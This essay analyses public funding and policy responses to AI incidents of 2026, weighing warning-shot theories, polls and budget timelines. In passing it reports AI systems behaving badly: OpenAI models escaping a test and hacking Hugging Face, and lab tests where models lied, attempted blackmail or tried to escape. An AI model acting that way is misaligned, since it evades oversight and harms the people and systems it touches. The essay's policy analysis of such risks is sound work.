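Britain's extra money for its institute slightly exceeds the original taskforce's entire budget, even after adjusting for inflation. The October package also gave more money to security than to developing AI, which is unusual. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the items announced before the Budget at £621 million in total, of which £415 million was for the four security programmes. The rest included investment in AI companies and chip design.

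The American balance is very different. On 22 July, eight days before Anthropic's first disclosure, the White House's science adviser discussed a $5 billion pledge for using AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even spread over ten years, the annual amount would be fifty times CAISI's maximum. Meanwhile, overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts the proposed total for the main science agencies at $22.8 billion, 31.3 per cent less than in 2026.

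The $5 billion cannot be a response to the break-ins. A government also need not spend as much on testing a technology as on using it. Testing costs less, and a few million dollars a year was enough to find most of the large asteroids. But $10 million is a small budget for a centre that has to keep up with several of the richest companies in the world.

NIST's budget may shrink further in 2027. The House bill provides $725 million for its research programmes, excluding projects requested by individual members, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $119 million, or 14 per cent, below 2026, and $4 million less than the administration requested. House appropriators approved the bill in May, before the summer's incidents, so it does not show how Congress would respond to them. Some members had already asked for NIST's AI work to be fully funded.

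The Senate committee published its version of the bill in November, after the incidents. It totals $81.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, and CAISI's current maximum funding would be about one eight-thousandth of that. The bill gives $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, including advanced AI chips. Congress is evidently willing to pay to keep AI technology away from rivals, but it spends far less on finding out what American models can do.

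### Was the public already worried?

Americans were uneasy about AI in the autumn of 2026. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said development was too fast, and only 8 per cent said it was too slow. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found this pattern in all five.

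Most of this concern predates the break-ins. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, 38 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 52 per cent by August 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61 per cent agreed that AI could threaten civilisation. In a poll that August for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up.

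These polls asked different questions, so a ten-point gap between two of them is weak evidence of a change in opinion. A question repeated just before and just after the disclosures would be better evidence. Still, the largest measured change came around the first half of 2023, when people were getting used to chatbots and experts were issuing their warnings. The worry existed before the incidents of 2026, though they may have made it more specific or more urgent.

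Public concern doesn't explain the budgets very well either. Roughly half of Americans or more have been worried since 2023, yet CAISI's maximum has not grown since then. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI than people in Asia and Latin America, so nervousness alone is unlikely to explain why Britain has spent so much more than the United States. Downs would have expected public interest to fade once people learned what a solution would cost. Worry about AI has lasted, perhaps because people keep encountering the technology at work and on their phones, but in the United States it has mostly led to proposals and promises.

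### Cryptography and the December tests

Another alarm came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist future quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards, though the panel expected the method to improve. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in the standards.

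The same week, US officials urged a faster switch to the new codes because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse. They did not announce a pause.

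These findings differ politically from an oil spill because officials heard about the weaknesses before the public did, there is nothing to photograph, and fixing them depends partly on secrecy. The White House already has a plan to move civilian federal systems to the new codes, which its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. If the discoveries lead to new spending, it will probably fund a faster version of that programme. No new spending had been announced by 5 December.

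On 1 December the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The test conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the improvement was very fast, as no model had beaten the institute's small and weakly defended network until April. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026).

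The £120 million for the institute came five weeks before this report, so the report cannot have prompted the funding. If anything, public money helped produce the report, because it had paid for the people who ran the test. Similarly, NASA gave a small grant in 2013 for the ATLAS telescopes, one of which found the asteroid that caused the alarm of early 2025. Governments that pay experts to look for a danger should expect more alarms, including some about threats that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

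### When later budgets could respond

Most of the official responses are only weeks old. The table sorts the main ones and gives the next point at which each could produce a result.

| Response | Kind | New public money by 5 December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | None found | Auditors by 31 December; standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Commission inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation, not yet formally opened | None found | A decision on formal proceedings, perhaps in December |
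| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | None | Would need reintroducing in the new Congress |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill, approved in committee before the incidents | Bill to authorise | None | Would need reintroducing unless it passes by January |
| American budget for 2027 | Request and draft appropriations | No increase for CAISI found | Stopgap funding ends on 11 December |
| British Budget of October 2026 | Government spending plan | £160 million aimed at AI systems themselves | Annual budgets of the institute and the new unit |
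| Warnings about cryptography | Official advice and a reported request to pause research | None found | Possible changes to the existing replacement programme |

The lack of new American appropriations is only weak evidence that the summer's incidents had no effect, because the administration sent Congress its 2027 request in April, more than three months before Anthropic's first disclosure. Congress could still add money to the final 2027 bills, but another continuing resolution would probably leave CAISI's funding close to its present level.

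The 2028 request, due in February 2027, is more likely to show a response to the incidents. But agencies' drafts were due in September, the month of Anthropic's last disclosure, so officials would have had to add any response late. The 2029 request, for money available from October 2028, is the first that NIST can draft entirely after the incidents. By then, the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections or whatever AI models have done in the meantime could also explain any increase.

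## What a larger AI event might do to public budgets

Outside Britain, the AI incidents of 2026 have led to very little new public funding. Many people who work on AI safety expect a "warning shot" to change that, meaning a bigger event that is harmful or alarming enough to reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. But most of them hope it will lead to regulation or a treaty, which governments can adopt without spending much.

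### Waiting for a Chernobyl

In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He imagined AI systems, alone or under human direction, attacking the energy supply and bringing down power grids or the financial system for an extended period. He thought the world could recover and that leaders "other than Trump" would take notice. Hinton made this forecast as an expert on neural networks, not on power grids or legislatures.

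Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act, as NDTV reported in *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he recalls the head of an AI company telling him the same thing. The executive called such a disaster the best case, because governments might otherwise never step in.

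Some people thought the warning had come in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, calling it "a clear warning shot". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge doubted that one incident would produce regulation but thought that several close together might. Both men already worked on AI risk, so their views are weak evidence of how a budget committee would react.

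Chernobyl is an odd model for anyone who wants more public money. *When have warning shots led to international…*, an essay in the newsletter The Option Space, describes how governments agreed two binding treaties within five months of the explosion in April 1986, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance. It helped that the fallout had crossed borders, that its source was beyond dispute, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts and lawyers and counted the Soviet Union as a member. But a promise to warn neighbouring countries costs governments little. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry, rather than the government, paid for a new inspection body. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

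### The fire alarm argument

The best-known reply, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), begins with a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38 per cent of the time. Each person in a group saw the others sitting calmly and didn't want to look foolish.

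Yudkowsky argued that there would be no equivalent of a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm bell is, since most alarms are false. But people leave when the bell rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted him as saying that people would "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

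Yudkowsky's prediction has held up only in part. The embarrassment faded in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction, and most Americans now tell pollsters they are worried. But he was writing about action, and a $10 million testing centre at a time when most people are worried is fairly close to what he expected.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a web page for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason for doubt. It argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies might say the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics.

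This assumes a fairly sharp jump in ability between systems that would fail and systems that would succeed. If ability rises gradually and many companies run many models, some could visibly fail at ambitious things before any succeeds. The break-ins of 2026 are mild evidence for this, since people caught the models, though none was trying to take power. The book's web page also concedes that politicians could use a minor disaster to justify a much larger response, as American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government did after the September 2001 attacks.

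### One incident, several lessons

Within a day of OpenAI's disclosure, people were using the Hugging Face incident to argue for different policies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that he wanted unrestricted open models because the safeguards on American models had blocked his staff's defensive work, and they had turned to a Chinese model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support open models that could compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models. He said they would then have to protect the people who could no longer use those models to defend themselves, perhaps by building defensive AI at public expense.

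What Trager forecasts would cost a government far more than mandatory safety tests, which companies could pay for. So even if an event persuades everybody that something is wrong, how much the government spends can still depend on which explanation is most convincing.

Elmore argues in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that people must know beforehand what would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens, and see what to do next. This resembles Kingdon's view that an event has the most effect when people are already worried about the problem.

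Even people who have studied AI risk disagree widely about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts, in which the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* mentions a study in which sceptics expected to raise their estimate only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent after warning shots that killed 100,000 people. People are poor at predicting how a disaster would affect them, so the real change might be much larger. But legislators could vote to fund protection against another attack on that scale without believing that AI will cause extinction.

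### Do repeated alarms help or hurt?

Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 25* that an OpenAI employee told TIME the Hugging Face incident looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If insiders can get used to models breaking out, perhaps the public can too. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this happened with laboratory tests in which AI systems lied, attempted blackmail or tried to escape. Each result was easy to dismiss as rare or contrived, and the next, slightly worse one was no longer news.

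Hurricanes provide some evidence that public attention to disasters can dull. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to compare public interest in six hurricanes before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower for the later storms. The researchers suggest that the overload of information, misinformation and partisan argument during the pandemic made later disasters less able to hold attention. However, each group had only six storms, and hurricanes differ greatly in where they land and what they destroy.

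By contrast, *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites work on floods which found that accumulated experience tends to open policy windows, rather than single disasters. That supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's hope. The asteroid alarms fit neither pattern well, since NASA's search budget doubled around the first big alarm, in 1998, and hardly changed after the more serious Apophis alarm in 2004.

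Both effects could occur at once. The public may lose interest by the tenth AI break-in, while officials, who have more influence on budgets and have to deal with each break-in, become steadily more convinced of the threat.

### When fear pays for a race

A frightened government may also spend money on building AI faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence to explain why a warning shot might not slow anyone down. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one of two companies is certain to release a dangerous system, and either company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If there is no disaster, the company that releases first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If there is a disaster, each loses D.

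- Going first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1D.
- Waiting is worth −0.1D, because the rival's system is just as dangerous.

Even if a warning shot convinces both companies that a disaster would be far worse than they had thought, going first is still better by 90, because D cancels out. Now suppose that one company thinks its rival's system has a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Waiting is then worth −0.2D, so going first is better by 90 + 0.1D, and a larger D gives that company more reason to hurry.

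The result depends on the assumption that somebody will release the system, which a treaty or law could change. The paper accepts this and says a severe enough shock could lead regulators to make companies liable for disasters. Governments would have to pay inspectors to enforce such rules.

*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, is more hopeful. It argues that governments can wait for a disaster when only other people's lives are at stake, but AI threatens politicians themselves. Once they understand this, they should treat AI like the threat of war. The essay's best example is nuclear weapons, which governments did take seriously before anyone had detonated one. But the American government's main response was to build the bomb. Governments that understand a danger early can spend enormous sums on it without making anyone safer.

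### Four possible events

In 2026 *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* proposed eight tests for an effective warning shot. It should be likely, early enough to matter, visceral, sudden, unexpected and plainly connected to AI. It should also turn people against further AI development, and a policy should be ready. The essay calls for governments to halt work on superintelligence, so it counts an event as a failure if the response goes into defence instead, even though such an event could increase public spending on protection.

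The table is a set of forecasts about four events, and the entries are rough judgements.

| Event | Visible harm | Can anyone prove the cause? | Likely blame | Plans that money could fund | Who could spend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent cuts off power or fuel | High, if daily life stops | Often | A hostile state, the utility or the AI developer | Finding and fixing weak systems | Cyber security agencies |
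| AI helps someone release a pathogen | Very high | Probably not AI's part in it | The attacker | Vaccines, disease monitoring, cleaner air | Health departments |
| A widely used model deceives its operators | Little or none | The behaviour, but perhaps not its meaning | The developer | Testing, incident reporting | CAISI, AI Security Institute |
| A rival state suddenly moves ahead | None | Usually | The government that fell behind | Research, chips, military AI | Defence and science departments |

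The political response to a damaging cyberattack depends more on the disruption it causes than on the technical skill behind it. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people elsewhere noticed. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Within weeks, federal officials ordered pipeline companies to report attacks, a requirement that cost the companies more than it cost the Treasury.

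Investigators can often tell when an AI agent carried out a cyberattack. In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, they could tell from the speed of the code changes. The essay expects people to respond by demanding AI for defence, and Britain's October package already pays for some. Of the four events, this one is probably the most likely to bring in money for protection quickly, because agencies know what to buy. But if the attack came from an enemy during a wider crisis, most of the money might go to the armed forces.

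After a biological attack, investigators might never learn whether AI had helped. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of it. An AI company's records might identify the user, but only if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could also split the work between several accounts or run an open model privately. Health departments could still spend money well, because vaccines and air filters work whatever the origin of the disease. But without evidence of AI's role, the money would be much less likely to reach anyone who tests AI models.

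**Proof of deception.** Such proof would resemble the discovery of the ozone hole more than an oil spill, because it would be a scientific finding with nothing for the public to see. Scientists were able to settle the cause of the ozone hole within weeks by measuring chlorine monoxide and ozone from aircraft over Antarctica. Researchers have no equally accepted way to measure whether a model intends to deceive, so the developer could call the behaviour a training error and promise a fix. I would expect the finding to lead to a small amount of research money, though even $50 million would be several times CAISI's present maximum.

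**A rival's advance.** Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, harmed nobody, but Congress passed a major education law within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. A similar advance in AI by a rival would probably lead to more spending than the other three events, nearly all of it on catching up. Battlefield success would have a similar effect, because a country that sees robots saving its soldiers will want more robots. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent.

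Supporters of protection have prepared some plans. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies report incidents to a government agency, with named contacts on both sides and emergency phone lines open all day. A short form would describe what happened, its effects and the company's response. Most near misses would need no further action, but the agency could coordinate containment if an incident threatened to get worse. Such an office would cost little enough to start with existing funds. It is less clear what the government should do in a full emergency, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists a suitable emergency plan among its open questions.

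### An event on 1 March 2027

Suppose that an AI agent shuts down a regional power grid for four days, starting on 1 March 2027. The timing might be politically favourable. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht forecasts that both parties will enter 2027 feeling that they must do something about AI before the next election. But the event would come a few weeks too late for the president's 2028 budget request.

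The next table uses real precedents for how quickly Congress acts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress provided $40 billion in a law signed seven days later. In 2020, the first emergency law on COVID-19, worth $8.3 billion, came 46 days after the first confirmed American case. The 1991 law that let the Pentagon transfer defence money to secure Soviet weapons came 115 days after the coup attempt in Moscow began.

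| Route | Decision | Earliest spending | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency appropriation, at the speed of 2001 | Law signed 8 March 2027 | Mid-March 2027 | About 2 weeks |
| Transfer that existing law already allows | Agency notifies Congress in mid-March | About 1 April 2027 | 1 month |
| Emergency appropriation, at the speed of 2020 | Law signed 16 April 2027 | Late April 2027 | About 8 weeks |
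| Transfer that needs a new law, at the speed of 1991 | Law signed about 24 June 2027 | July 2027 | 4 months |
| Extra money in the 2028 appropriations | Congress finishes on time | 1 October 2027 | 7 months |
| Ordinary request for 2029 | Agency asks in September 2027 | 1 October 2028 | 19 months |

These are the earliest dates, and spending could be much slower, as it was in the Pentagon's Soviet programme. An agency can add money to an existing contract within weeks, but it needs months to hire specialists, and AI companies can offer the same people far higher salaries. A continuing resolution in October 2027 would delay the extra 2028 money further, and another a year later would delay the money from the 2029 request.

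Existing transfer authority would let agencies move money without a vote in Congress. Annual appropriations laws have usually let the Commerce Department move up to 5 per cent of an account, so long as no account grows by more than 10 per cent. NIST's main research account is about $1.25 billion, so it could gain about $125 million, more than ten times the maximum Congress has set for CAISI. But another Commerce programme would have to give up the money, and Congress would probably object if NIST exceeded CAISI's maximum. The Pentagon can usually move several billion dollars a year, so the fastest money might come from the military, which would have a strong influence on how it was spent.

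The delay matters more for AI than it did for asteroids because AI models can become more capable while Congress debates. In 2026 they took about eight months to go from beating the AI Security Institute's small test network to taking over its hardest one. The ordinary budget request would take more than twice that long to produce any money. Progress might slow, but an agency writing its request in September 2027 would be unwise to ask for equipment to test that month's models. Staff and computing power would still be useful in October 2028, whatever the models could do by then.

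### What COVID-19 left behind

If the size of a catastrophe were enough to secure lasting preparedness, COVID-19 should have secured it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts the pandemic's worldwide toll at 15 million to 35 million extra deaths.

In September 2021 the Biden administration published *American Pandemic Preparedness*, a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The largest share, $24.2 billion, was for vaccines, and one aim was to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The White House wanted Congress to include a first instalment of $15 billion in a large social spending bill. House Democrats reduced that to a few billion dollars, and the bill stalled in the Senate that December.

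In its budget request for fiscal year 2023, the administration asked for a further $81.7 billion over five years for the health department's pandemic work. The next year it lowered the request to $20 billion. Congress provided neither amount.

In December 2022 Congress did create a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. The combined annual budget of the national medical stockpile and BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments for emergencies, also rose from about $1.3 billion in 2021 to about $2 billion in 2024, an increase of roughly a third after inflation. But the extra $700 million a year was only about a tenth of what the 2021 plan would have added.

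Even these gains proved vulnerable in 2025, when the Trump administration left the new White House office with almost no staff and the health department wound down 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In 2026, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* listed protective equipment, vaccine distribution plans, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air as measures governments could pay for, and said they had done "surprisingly little" of this.

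If Anyone Builds It adds the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous. Experts had worried about laboratory leaks before 2020, and many thought one might have started the COVID-19 pandemic. Yet such research was still under way around the world in August 2025 with few restrictions, although the United States seemed ready to stop funding it. A ban would have cost almost nothing, so expense cannot explain the delay. The argument over the pandemic's origin had become partisan, which made agreement harder.

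DeLeo, Thomas Birkland and colleagues questioned early on whether the pandemic was a focusing event. They counted mentions of infectious diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times from 1995 to the summer of 2020. COVID-19 profoundly affected both, but it did not fit the definition of a focusing event because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over months, and it was not confined to one place. The researchers also found little sign that the government was learning lessons for the next disease. Their data covered only the first few months of the pandemic, which is too short a period to judge lasting change, but budgets since then largely support that finding.

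A sudden AI attack on a power grid would fit the definition of a focusing event better than COVID-19 did, so the pandemic may be too pessimistic a guide to how budgets would respond. COVID-19 is a closer match for an AI-assisted biological attack, in which the harm would also build up over weeks and the cause might stay in dispute. In both cases, spending on the emergency would compete with spending on preparation for the next one. Congress approved its first COVID-19 money eleven days after the White House asked for it, but then declined for years to fund the separate preparedness plan. Anyone who wants lasting protection after an AI disaster would do well to get it into the first emergency bill.
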